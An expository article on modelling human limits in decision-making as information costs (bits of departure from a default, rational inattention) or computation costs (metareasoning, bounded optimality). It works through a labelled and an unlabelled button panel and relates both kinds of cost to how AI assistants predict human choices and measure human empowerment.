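# Information costs and computation costs as models of human limits

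## What are the two ways of modelling human limits, and why does an assistant need one?

Bounded rationality is the study of how people choose when they have limited knowledge, time and computing power. Mathematical models of it often represent these limits as costs, which come in two kinds. An information cost grows with the number of bits by which a person's choices depart from a default or depend on the situation. A computation cost is a penalty on the steps, samples, time or memory the person uses to reach a choice. The kind of cost in a model matters when designing AI assistants, because an assistant often has to predict what a person will do before it can help.

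### Two panels of buttons

An invented example uses two control panels, each with 16 buttons. Each button on a panel reliably produces a different outcome, such as making coffee or opening the blinds. On the labelled panel, every button is marked with its outcome. The unlabelled panel has the same 16 outcomes, but its buttons are unmarked and in an order the person does not know. To use it, the person must press buttons and see what happens, or work out the wiring from a diagram. The figures for both panels are calculated, not measured.

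Someone who wants coffee can read the labels on the labelled panel and press the right button. On the unlabelled panel, their first press has a 1 in 16 chance of bringing coffee. If wrong presses do no harm and they never try a button twice, they need 8.5 presses on average. Yet on both panels a single press can produce any of the outcomes, so a description of the wiring alone would not distinguish them. To predict the difference, a model has to include what the person knows about the buttons, how they find out more, and how reliably they act on what they know.

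### Simon's idea

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a person who could work out the results of every alternative and rank them all consistently. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this person with one whose choices fit the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. For example, a house seller takes the first offer above a price they set in advance, without waiting to learn whether a better one will come.

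Simon also described something very close to the unlabelled panel. A person may know what each outcome is worth but not which action leads to which outcome. In the extreme case, as far as the person knows, any action might lead to any outcome. Finding out takes effort, so the person must also decide how much to find out. Simon suggested first picking out the satisfactory outcomes, then investigating only the actions that might lead to them. Simon tried this kind of search on two chess positions and estimated that it cut about 10²⁴ legal continuations to fewer than 100.

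In his Nobel lecture two decades later, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) admitted that the early idea had been mostly negative: rationality is bounded "when it falls short of omniscience". People fall short because they do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate the consequences. His positive account relied on two concepts, search and satisficing (stopping at the first alternative that meets one's level of aspiration). One can also treat search as ordinary maximisation, in which a person stops once another look would cost more than it returns. Simon had shown this in 1956, but thought it described people poorly, because someone who finds the original problem too complex can hardly estimate the marginal costs and returns of searching it. That objection applies to much of the later work on information and computation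 costs, which describes people as finding the best available balance between the value of a choice and the cost of making it.

The term now covers much more than Simon used it for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* applies it to a wide range of descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) sorts several of these by what they limit. Under "metalevel rationality", an agent trades utility against computation costs, so it must decide what to compute next and when to stop. "Bounded optimality" restricts the complexity of the programs an agent can run. The paper's own approach limits the information that can pass from an agent's utilities to its decisions. Researchers in the heuristics tradition reject general optimality principles and study collections of simple rules instead.

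### Measuring choices in bits

Information costs rest on a few quantities from information theory, most of which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, set out in compact form. Entropy measures uncertainty about something before anyone observes it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A button press has an entropy of 4 bits if it is equally likely to land on any of 16 buttons, and zero if it is certain to land on the coffee button.

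KL divergence is the number of bits by which one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

In models of choice, q is usually the default policy p0, which gives the probability that a person would take each action before any deliberation. Suppose p0 gives each of the 16 buttons the same probability. A person who always presses the coffee button departs from p0 by 4 bits. Someone who presses it half the time and otherwise picks at random from the other 15 departs by only about 1.05 bits. Going from pressing coffee half the time to always pressing it therefore adds about 2.95 bits.

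Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, on average:

MI(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. Take a person who is equally likely to want any of the 16 outcomes. If they never err at the labelled panel, each press reveals 4 bits about what they wanted. If they guess at the unlabelled panel, each press reveals nothing. This particular quantity, the mutual information between a person's situation and their action, goes by the name of policy complexity.

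Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce:

capacity = max over p(x) of MI(X; Y).

A switch that always controls its lamp correctly is a channel with a capacity of 1 bit. If the lamp does the opposite of the switch's setting 11% of the time, at random, the capacity drops to half a bit. If the lamp does the opposite every time, the capacity is 1 bit again, because you can still tell the switch's setting from the lamp.

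The last ingredient is a rule for imperfect choice. Under the Boltzmann rule the probability of an action rises with its value V(a):

P(a) ∝ p0(a) · exp(β · V(a)).

The inverse temperature β governs how strongly choice follows value. With two options worth 1 and 0 and an even default, a person picks the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The rule is linked to information costs because it maximises expected value minus 1/β times the KL divergence from p0, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

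### What an assistant has to know

An assistance setting is one in which an AI system must predict a person's choices to help them. Suppose an assistant sees someone press the seventh button, and the blinds open. At the labelled panel, it can infer that the person wanted light, and might switch on a lamp as well. At the unlabelled panel, if the person was guessing, the same press is no evidence about what they wanted. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) discusses a rival to its own approach, "assistance games", in which the AI starts out uncertain about the human's utility function and learns it through interaction. To infer aims from actions in this way, the AI needs a model of how aims produce actions.

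Other researchers would have the assistant leave the person's goal unknown and work to keep many possibilities open for them. The assistant then needs a measure of how much a person can do. One candidate is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define as the most information that an agent could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own sensors. Applied to a person's actions A and the later state of the world S′, it is a channel capacity:

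empowerment = max over p(a) of MI(A; S′).

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues show. With 16 outcomes, it is 4 bits for both the labelled and the unlabelled panel.

The tie follows from the definition. Klyubin and colleagues write that to measure an agent's potential influence, one must "disregard the actual behaviour of the agent", as if one had removed its controller and kept only its body. The formula uses the probabilities p(a) that maximise the information the channel carries. On the panels, that means pressing all 16 buttons equally often, although nobody who wanted coffee would press them that way. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) write in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the maximising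 behaviour is "not a model of what the human will do".

The theory can account for a person's ignorance through context-free empowerment, which Salge and colleagues define for an agent that does not know which state the world is in. If the person at the unlabelled panel considers every possible wiring equally likely, each button leads to each outcome with probability 1/16, and the context-free empowerment of a single press is zero. The theory still does not describe how quickly a person would learn the wiring, or how often they would make mistakes after learning it.

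In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) ran into the same problem while training interfaces that turn a user's raw signals into a machine's actions. Randomly shuffling the keys of a keyboard doesn't change how much information flows from typist to screen, since each key still produces one character, but the new layout would probably be harder to use. They therefore scored interfaces using data on what users actually do, assuming that people give noisier commands through a less intuitive interface. Each score was the mutual information between the user's command and the change it produced, represented by the states before and after together. Across 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze controls, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. That is useful for a score computed without knowing the task, but the score is far from a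 substitute for measuring success.

Mutual information also fails to distinguish success from failure, even when it is measured from real behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person with two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time. They then swap the wires, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal in both cases, but the person succeeds nine times in ten with the original wiring and never with the swapped one. The comparison holds the person's behaviour fixed. A real user would presumably notice the swap and adapt, but how soon again depends on the person.

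### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham start from success instead. Their goal-attainment capability C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a person in state s would reach goal g if they pursued it:

- C(s, g) = 1 if g already holds in s;
- C(s, g) = 0 if g does not hold and no further moves remain;
- C(s, g) = γ · E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

Here s′ is the next state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts goals that take longer to reach. The expectation E averages over what the person would do in pursuit of g, along with the behaviour of the AI system and of other people. Individual power then combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

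I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. This gives more weight to goals that a person can reach reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. If they can instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different results in all, they have zero bits at ζ = 2, because the four goals at probability ½ contribute ¼ each, which sums to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. A person who can reach k goals for sure has log₂ k bits of power. Ignoring discounting, a person who never errs at the labelled panel therefore has 4 bits, the same as their empowerment.

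Empowerment and individual power can differ for two reasons. The first is that individual power counts only influence over things that might be goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals in which a board of seven irrelevant toggles gives a person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps but no way to reach any goal, while an interface on which they can reach all four gives only 3.7 bits. This reason doesn't apply to the panels, where every outcome is a possible goal. The second is that individual power requires a model of the person, and empowerment doesn't. Computing the expectation in C requires specifying how likely the person is to take each action in pursuit of each goal.

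Heitzig and Potham take that model as given. In their worked examples, the person either follows the Boltzmann rule or picks the best action except for an occasional mistake. An earlier version of their theory, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), mixed Boltzmann choice with habit. In that version, the AI system also assumes that people are cautious and expect the worst response it has not ruled out. This assumption rewards the system for "properly labelling its buttons", because a label commits it to one response and so makes the person's actions more effective, whatever the goal. They say they chose the assumption for the incentive it creates, not for its realism.

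The Boltzmann rule alone does not realistically model how people use both panels. To someone who wants coffee, the coffee button is worth 1 and the others 0 on both panels, so a single β gives the same prediction for both. A person who presses the right labelled button 95% of the time has a β of about 5.7, but the same person's first press at the unlabelled panel is a guess, which fits a β of 0. The rule can use the person's own expectations instead of the true values. Every unlabelled button then looks equally good, and any β predicts a guess, but the model still needs an account of how the expectations improve.

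Reliable choice is 4 bits from an even default on both panels, so the number of bits does not distinguish them. With an information cost, the modeller can instead set a higher cost per bit for the panel without labels. With a computation cost, the modeller counts steps. The labelled panel takes a glance along the labels, while the unlabelled one takes an average of 8.5 test presses. A person's inference budget n, the number of steps they take before acting, may run out before they finish.

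It is unclear whether the two kinds of cost differ in substance or are the same cost in different units. If they differ, which predicts people better, especially when an assistant has to anticipate their choices? And since individual power depends on a model of the person, would replacing one cost with the other change the estimate of how much that person can do?

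## How do information costs work?

The basic model of an information cost combines the utility U(a) of each action with the default policy p0(a) and the inverse temperature β. The person chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximise

F(p) = Σ p(a) · U(a) − (1/β) · D(p‖p0).

The first term is the expected utility. The second is the KL divergence from the default, in nats, multiplied by the price per nat. Ortega and colleagues call F the free energy, after a quantity in physics with nearly the same form.

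### From the trade-off to a choice rule

The solution takes a few lines of algebra. Start by tilting the default towards the better actions:

p*(a) = p0(a) · exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(a) · exp(βU(a)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives

U(a) = (1/β) · [ln Z + ln(p*(a)/p0(a))].

Put this into F, and the two terms in ln p0(a) cancel:

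F(p) = (1/β) · ln Z − (1/β) · D(p‖p*).

Only the last term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so F is largest when p equals p*. The person therefore does best by taking each action with a probability proportional to p0(a) · exp(βU(a)). The maximum of F is (1/β) · ln Z, which is the value of the decision to the person after subtracting the information cost.

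As β approaches 0, the cost of information grows without bound, exp(βU(a)) approaches 1 for every action, and the person follows the default. As β approaches infinity, the cost of information falls to zero and the person always takes the best action. If several actions tie for best, the person chooses among them in proportion to their default probabilities. For values of β in between, the odds of one action against another are the default odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in utility). An action with a default probability of zero therefore stays at zero for every finite β, however good it is, so a modeller has to be careful about leaving any action out of p0.

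If the default is uniform, p0(a) is the same for every action and cancels, leaving the plain Boltzmann rule, in which probability is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that quantal response equilibrium, a game theory model in which players follow the Boltzmann rule, is a special case of this kind. It amounts to giving every player a uniform default.

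### The panels with a price per bit

Suppose that the right button on either panel is worth 1, the other 15 are worth 0, and the default is uniform. The probability of pressing the right button is then

e^β / (e^β + 15).

The table gives some calculated values. The price per bit is 0.69/β, in units of the value of the right outcome.

| β | Price per bit | Chance of pressing the right button | Bits of departure from the default |
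|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 6% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 33% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 57% | 1.34 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 91% | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 99.5% | 3.93 |

As the information cost falls, β rises and the person's chance of success, p, increases smoothly, with no threshold at which they suddenly master the panel or give up on it. A small increase in β raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase. The curve is steepest where the person is right half the time, at β = ln 15, or about 2.71, and flattens out towards both ends.

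These figures hold for both panels, since labels do not enter the formula.

### Where the default comes from

So far the modeller has supplied the default. But someone who makes the same kind of choice many times could acquire a default suited to that choice, and the modeller can use the theory to calculate the best one.

Let ρ(s) be the probability of each situation s, and let π(a|s) be the person's choice rule, which gives the probability of each action in that situation. Averaged over situations, the rule takes action a with probability p̄(a) = Σ ρ(s) · π(a|s). The average divergence from a default p0 then splits into two parts:

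Σ ρ(s) · D(π(·|s)‖p0) = MI(S; A) + D(p̄‖p0).

The second part vanishes if the default equals p̄, the person's own average behaviour. The first part is the mutual information between situation and action, or policy complexity, and no choice of default can remove it. A person with the best possible default therefore pays only for the bits by which their actions depend on the situation. Doing the same thing in every situation is free. The best choice rule has the same form as before:

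π(a|s) ∝ p̄(a) · exp(βU(s, a)).

This is circular, because the rule depends on p̄ and p̄ is an average of the rule. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method in information theory, finds both by updating them in turn. It starts with a guess at the default p̄ that gives every action some probability, and computes the best rule for that default. It then averages this rule over the situations to get a new default, and repeats. Each step maximises the same objective over either the rule or the default, so no step can lower the objective, and the process converges on the best solution.

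A person at the labelled panel wants coffee half the time and each of the other 15 outcomes one time in 30. With β = 3 and a uniform starting guess, the default probability of the coffee button starts at 6%, rises to 30%, 53%, 64% and 71% in successive rounds, and settles at 87%. The person therefore presses the coffee button 87% of the time, although they want coffee only half the time. They get coffee 99% of the time when they want it, but when they want something else, they get it only 15% of the time.

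Overall they are right 57% of the time, exactly as often as someone with β = 3 who wants all 16 outcomes equally often. But they use only 0.30 bits per press, compared with 1.34, because they rely mostly on habit. If β falls below 2.71, they stop distinguishing between situations and press the coffee button every time, which is right 50% of the time. Even here, success climbs gradually from 50% as β rises past 2.71, with no jump.

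### Rational inattention

The version with mutual information became influential in economics, where researchers wanted to explain why prices and spending respond to news slowly and somewhat erratically. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modeled people as acting on observations that reach them only through a channel of limited capacity. This produced effects much like those of the adjustment costs that economists had been adding to their models. In *Rational inattention*, Sims (2005) explains that the approach is appealing because one limit might replace many special assumptions. It also fits the common experience of coming across far more relevant information than one acts on.

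In this theory, people choose what to be uncertain about and how uncertain to be. Sims illustrates this with someone who must divide their wealth between spending now and spending later, and who would ideally spend half now. This person chooses a joint probability distribution of spending and wealth, rather than an amount to spend, subject to a limit on the mutual information between the two. Spending then follows wealth only loosely, and the calculation determines the distribution of the errors. As the cost of information falls, spending approaches half of wealth. Sims criticised several earlier papers for assuming normally distributed errors without checking that people would choose them.

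In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) worked out the theory for choices from a list. Their decision maker does not know what each option is worth. They can investigate in any way they like, at a cost proportional to the expected reduction in entropy, then pick the option that looks best. Distinguishing between two findings that lead to the same choice would add to the cost without improving the choice, so under the optimal strategy they choose each option under only one belief. The modeller can therefore leave out the findings and work directly with the probability of each choice, given the true values.

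The result is the rule above, with the default equal to the average probability of choosing each option. Economists call it a generalised logit, because they call the Boltzmann rule a "logit". When the options look alike beforehand, the default is uniform and the rule reduces to the ordinary logit, one of the most common models of choice in economics. One earlier derivation of the logit assumed that the errors in people's valuations follow the extreme value distribution. Matějka and McKay write that nobody had given a clear economic or psychological reason for this assumption.

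The rational inattention version of the logit also fixes a known fault in the ordinary one. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The ordinary logit now gives each of the three a probability of one third, so the train's probability falls from one half even though the new bus differs only in colour. A rationally inattentive traveller knows that the buses are equivalent and has no reason to use attention to tell them apart. The train keeps its probability of one half, and the buses share the rest.

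Another consequence, described in *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), is that people often consider only a few of the available actions, even when they could choose from a continuous range. For example, a shop might alternate between a regular price and a sale price instead of adjusting its price slightly every day. The coffee drinker who never tries another button is an extreme case.

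### Policy compression

Psychologists use the same mathematics under the name of policy compression. In *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021), the person maximises β times the expected reward, minus the mutual information between situation and action. Dividing by β gives the economists' objective. However, Matějka and McKay use mutual information to measure how much someone finds out about options whose values they do not know, while Bhui and colleagues use it to measure how finely the mind has to distinguish between situations in order to act differently in them. A person's ability to make these distinctions can be limited even when everything they need to know is in front of them.

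This interpretation explains some apparently irrational behaviour as a way of saving information. The term p̄(a) in the choice rule biases people towards the actions they take most often, whatever the situation. Psychologists had already observed such a tendency, which they call perseveration, and usually classed it as an error. Under policy compression, repeating actions is a sensible way to save bits, and the tendency should get stronger when fewer bits are available. Bhui and colleagues also suggest that people may take a longer but simpler route through a city to reduce the risk of getting lost. Experiments must determine whether people behave as predicted.

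### A price per bit or a limit in bits

Sims's original model sets a hard limit on information instead of a fixed price. The person maximises expected utility subject to MI(S; A) ≤ κ, where κ is their capacity. A binding limit has a shadow price, which is the extra utility that a little more capacity would bring. For any one decision, the two models give the same choice probabilities if 1/β is set to this shadow price. Matějka and McKay note that the models' predictions differ when the decision changes.

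Suppose someone at β = 3 learns that the right button is now worth twice as much. If each bit has a fixed cost, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that cost. They behave as if β were 6, use 3.64 bits instead of 1.34, and raise their success rate from 57% to 96%. If they instead have a hard limit of 1.34 bits, they were already using all of it, so their success rate stays at 57%.

The two models' predictions also differ when the panel is smaller. With two buttons, equally likely to be right, one bit is enough to choose correctly every time, so a person with a limit of 1.34 bits makes no mistakes. Someone who instead has a fixed cost per bit, with β = 3, still errs about 5% of the time, because removing the remaining errors would cost more than it is worth.

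Whether a fixed price or an overall limit is the better model may depend on how much of a person's life the model covers. Sims assumes that people divide a single capacity among everything they attend to. A decision that uses little of this capacity barely affects the shadow price, so for that decision an overall limit works much like a fixed price. An assistant that helps with one task at a time might therefore do well enough with a price, although it would have to expect the price to rise when the person is busy with something else.

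### Reasons for counting in bits

Nothing so far shows that effort should be proportional to bits. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derived a logarithmic relation between utility and probability from a few axioms, and their 2012 paper restates the argument in terms of costs. It considers the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities, and makes three assumptions:

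- The cost depends only on the probability of the result, given the starting point.
- Costs add up, so narrowing things down in two stages costs the same as doing it all at once.
- Less probable results cost more.

On the panels, a person might first narrow 16 equally likely buttons down to 4 and then the 4 down to 1. Each stage has a probability of ¼ and the two together have a probability of 1/16, so the cost of 1/16 must be twice the cost of ¼. For costs to add up this way for all probabilities, the cost of a probability p has to be −(1/β) · log p, which is the number of bits multiplied by a constant. Here each stage takes 2 bits and the whole takes 4.

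The algebra is sound, but the first axiom, that cost depends only on probability, assumes much of what is in dispute. It implies that two tasks with the same probabilities cost the same, even if one involves reading a label and the other tracing a wire. Anyone who doubts this will reject the axiom.

Ortega and Braun add an analogy from physics. A gas molecule moves freely inside a box, and a piston pushes it into a fraction p of the original volume. This gives −log₂ p bits of information about the molecule's position. At constant temperature T, the piston must do kT · ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume gives one bit and takes kT · ln 2 of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ortega and Braun argue that because every decision maker is a physical system, changing its state of information must also take work.

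The analogy supports a cost per bit but gives little indication of its size. Ortega and Braun compare the molecule with a coin, a door and a train, each of which can be in one of two positions. Setting any of them takes one bit, but turning a train around takes far more work than confining a molecule. Two mental tasks might differ in the same way. Apart from an argument that treats β as a number of samples, Ortega and Braun leave for later work the link between information costs and the time and memory that algorithms need.

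Coding theory gives a more practical reason for basing the cost on entropy. Matějka and McKay explain that if someone can ask any yes-or-no questions, and each has the same cost, their expected cost is proportional to the reduction in entropy. For example, four well-chosen questions identify one button out of 16. Sims adds that Shannon's measure applies equally to any message and any medium, so an economist can use it without first determining how attention works in the brain.

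Someone with limited powers may also be unable to solve such an optimisation problem. Ortega and colleagues raise this objection against rival theories in which people weigh the cost of thinking, because working out how much to think takes thought, which has its own cost, and so on without end. In their own account, the person does not do this calculation. They search until something interrupts them, and an outside observer can describe the result as a trade-off between utility and information. Maćkowiak and colleagues likewise treat rational inattention as an "as-if model". They expect it to fit best where people make the same decision many times with plenty of information available, and least well for sudden, one-off decisions.

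### How hard the answer is to find

The main objection to measuring information costs in bits is that it ignores how hard the right answer is to find. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of perception experiments, where it is much harder to see whether a display contains 49 or 51 balls of some colour than whether it contains 10 or 90. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the answer carries one bit of information in both cases, so the theory assigns both the same cost.

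Sims had already made a similar point about his own theory. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial of a new medicine, have a focus group compare two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. Each yields one bit if its two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, but Sims thought it "no help to decision making" to treat them as drawing on one limited capacity. Bits are a reasonable measure for information that is freely available and only needs attention, but a poor one for information that someone has to produce.

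The person at the unlabelled panel has to find out which button makes coffee. Rational inattention can represent this problem by treating the unknown position of the coffee button as the situation. All 16 positions are equally likely and the buttons look alike, so the ordinary logit applies, and the probability of success is again e^β / (e^β + 15). But this assumes that the person can get any information at the same cost per bit, for instance by asking whether the coffee button is in the left half of the panel, which would yield one bit. Pressing a button to see if it makes coffee yields only 0.34 bits on average, since the answer is nearly always no.

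A modeller can allow for this with a separate β for each panel, if there is behaviour on each panel to estimate it from. The modeller can also replace entropy with a cost function that depends on how similar the possibilities are. Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that different cost functions probably suit different situations, and regard entropy as a convenient benchmark.

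## How do computation costs work?

Suppose the person at the unlabelled panel has a wiring diagram that shows which button makes coffee. In one sense they already have all the information they need, but they still have to trace the wires through a tangle of lines, one at a time. A computation cost represents the effort this kind of work takes.

Models with a computation cost start from the procedures that a particular mind can run. On the panel, these might include tracing every wire, tracing a few and then guessing, or guessing straight away. The person uses the procedure h that maximises

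E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of running h].

A computation cost depends on the procedure a person uses to choose, whereas an information cost depends only on the choice probabilities. In a model with computation costs, the choice probabilities follow from whichever procedure is best. People in these models make mistakes when avoiding them would take more work than it is worth.

### Choosing what to think about

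A chess program cannot follow every possible line of play, so it needs a way to choose which lines to explore. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed using decision theory for this. The general idea is that a computation is worth doing if it is likely to improve the eventual decision enough. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to Good and to independent work by Matheson in the same year as Good's. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a theory of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, in several papers, including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They applied the theory to the board game Othello, with encouraging results.

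The theory treats thinking as a series of decisions. At each point, the person faces a meta-level decision problem, which is to choose the next computation or to stop and act. The problem has four ingredients:

- belief states, which describe what the person currently thinks about the value of each action;
- computations, each of which moves the person to a new belief state, with known probabilities;
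- a cost c for each computation;
- the option to stop, after which the person takes the action that looks best.

If b is the current belief state and b′ is the one that follows a computation k, the value of being in b is

V(b) = max { max over a of E[U(a) | b], max over k of (E[V(b′)] − c) }.

A person deciding whether to keep thinking compares the value of stopping now with the value of carrying on. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The person stops when no computation has a positive value. A computation that could not change what they do, directly or by leading to others, is never worth its cost. For example, someone who has already found the coffee button gains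 nothing by tracing the other wires.

*Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a program that applied this principle to emergency medicine. As the program analysed the case of a patient with breathing trouble, it narrowed the upper and lower bounds on a probability that mattered for treatment. Delay could harm the patient, so the program kept estimating the value of further analysis. When that estimate fell to zero, the program recommended the treatment that looked best.

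Finding the best sequence of computations can be difficult even in small problems. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second either 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Each uncertain option's two values are equally likely, and finding out which is correct costs 0.2. If the known option is worth very little, it is best to investigate the first option. If it is worth 1, it is best to start with the second. Computations therefore can't be ranked by giving each a fixed score that ignores the alternatives.

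A common shortcut is to assume that at most one more computation is possible. Under this one-step-ahead rule, a person computes only if a single computation would improve the decision by more than the computation costs. Hay and colleagues show that whenever a person following this rule would compute, the optimal policy is also to compute. But a person following the rule can stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change someone's mind.

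They also prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. A particular decision can take many more. Suppose someone is comparing an option that succeeds half the time with one whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. If c is small enough, it is best to keep simulating the second option as long as the numbers of successes and failures stay close. They can stay close for any length of time, so even under the optimal policy, the total cost of computation will occasionally exceed what the decision is worth.

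### The panel with a cost per inspection

Suppose that inspecting a button on the unlabelled panel means tracing its wire on the diagram. Each inspection costs c, measured in units of the value of coffee, and shows whether that button makes coffee. Unlike a test press, an inspection doesn't affect the blinds.

Consider a plan to make up to n inspections, stopping early if the coffee button turns up. If it doesn't, the person picks at random from the buttons they have not inspected. They find the coffee button with probability n/16. Otherwise they guess among 16 − n buttons, which adds another 1/16 to the chance of success however large n is. The plan therefore succeeds with probability

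(n + 1)/16.

The person makes k inspections if the coffee button is the kth they inspect, for k up to n, and n inspections if it is not among the first n. The average number is

(1 + 2 + … + n)/16 + n(16 − n)/16 = n(33 − n)/32.

Certainty takes 8.44 inspections on average and at most 15, since the last button needs no checking. The table gives the chance of success minus the expected cost for several plans.

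| Maximum inspections (n) | Chance of success | Average inspections | Net value at c = 0.05 | Net value at c = 0.10 | Net value at c = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 13% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 31% | 3.63 | 0.13 | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 56% | 6.25 | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| 12 | 81% | 7.88 | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| 15 | 100% | 8.44 | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

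The best plan is always at one end of the table: either make no inspections or continue until the right button is known. This is because each failed inspection leaves fewer candidates, which makes the next inspection more useful. With m buttons left, one more inspection raises the chance of success by 1/m, which is 1/16 at the start and 1/2 when only two buttons remain.

Full search raises the chance of success by 15/16 and takes 135/16 (about 8.44) inspections on average, so it beats guessing if c is below 1/9. Above 1/9, guessing is best. As c rises past 1/9, the person's success rate drops from 100% to about 6%, whereas with a cost per bit it changed smoothly.

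The one-step-ahead rule sets the threshold for guessing too low. It compares c with the 1/16 gained from the first inspection, so someone following it guesses whenever c is above 1/16, even though a full search is better until c reaches 1/9. At c = 0.08, guessing has an expected value of 0.06, while a full search is worth 0.33. If a friend ruled out four of the buttons, the same person would inspect instead of guessing, because an inspection would now add 1/12, which is more than 0.08.

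The jump might not be visible in data from many people. If c varies from person to person, or from day to day, the average success rate can fall gradually even though each person either searches fully or guesses. The result also depends on the cost per inspection staying constant. If people tire quickly enough, the best plan may be to stop partway.

If a deadline leaves someone time for only n inspections, and they have nothing better to do with that time, their success rate is (n + 1)/16. Each extra inspection adds 1/16, so the rate rises steadily with their inference budget rather than jumping.

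The same model covers the labelled panel, where an inspection means reading a label. If reading a label costs 0.005, a full search costs about 0.04 on average, and the person always finds the coffee button. The procedure is the same on both panels, but each step takes longer on the unlabelled one. A researcher could measure that difference with a stopwatch before seeing anyone choose.

### From single decisions to whole programs

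Metareasoning also takes computation, and Ortega and colleagues based their objection on this. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studied how to divide limited resources between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) objects that the meta-level problem is often harder than the original one. An agent that had to solve the meta-level problem perfectly before every decision might never act.

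Russell and Subramanian therefore changed the theory to optimise the machine's program. Under their standard, bounded optimality, a program is optimal if no other program that the machine can run would do better in the environments the machine will face. All of the program's steps run on that machine, including any that decide how long to think, so the comparison already includes their computation cost. Some program must be at least as good as all the others the machine can run, so the standard is attainable by definition. By contrast, a chess program that is only required to find the right move eventually could take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

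For the panels, a bounded-optimal program might contain a simple rule, such as "trace the wires if there are only a few buttons, and otherwise guess". The rule could be wrong on some panels and still be best overall, because the person doesn't have to calculate a threshold each time.

*Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) brought this approach into psychology. To explain a behaviour, the researcher specifies a machine, an environment and a utility function, then looks for the best program. In a test of whether someone can detect a faint signal, the machine might be a noisy sense organ that produces a "yes" when its reading passes a threshold. The possible programs are the possible thresholds, and the best one depends on the noise and on the rewards and penalties for each kind of answer. The researcher does this optimising, and the theory does not assume that the person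 does it too.

Lewis and colleagues also distinguish the environment that shaped a program from the one in which researchers observe it. A habit that works well in everyday life may therefore look foolish in a laboratory. They cite an earlier analysis of forgetting as an example. If people are less likely to need a fact as time passes, a memory that gradually loses old facts may be well adapted.

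Gershman and colleagues use "computational rationality" more broadly, for a set of ideas shared by AI, psychology and neuroscience. Their review includes systems that adjust how much they compute as they run, and systems that follow a policy worked out in advance. They also suggest that some well-known fallacies are side effects of good approximations. For example, people sometimes keep their first reading of a sentence after later words have ruled it out. A program that tracks only a few interpretations at a time will make the same mistake if it has already dropped the correct one.

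Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn these ideas into a research method. The researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, proposes a set of mental operations and their costs, and derives the best procedure. The researcher then compares the procedure's predictions with what people do and, if necessary, revises the assumptions and repeats the process. The cost is an opportunity cost, because time and attention spent on one decision are not available for the next.

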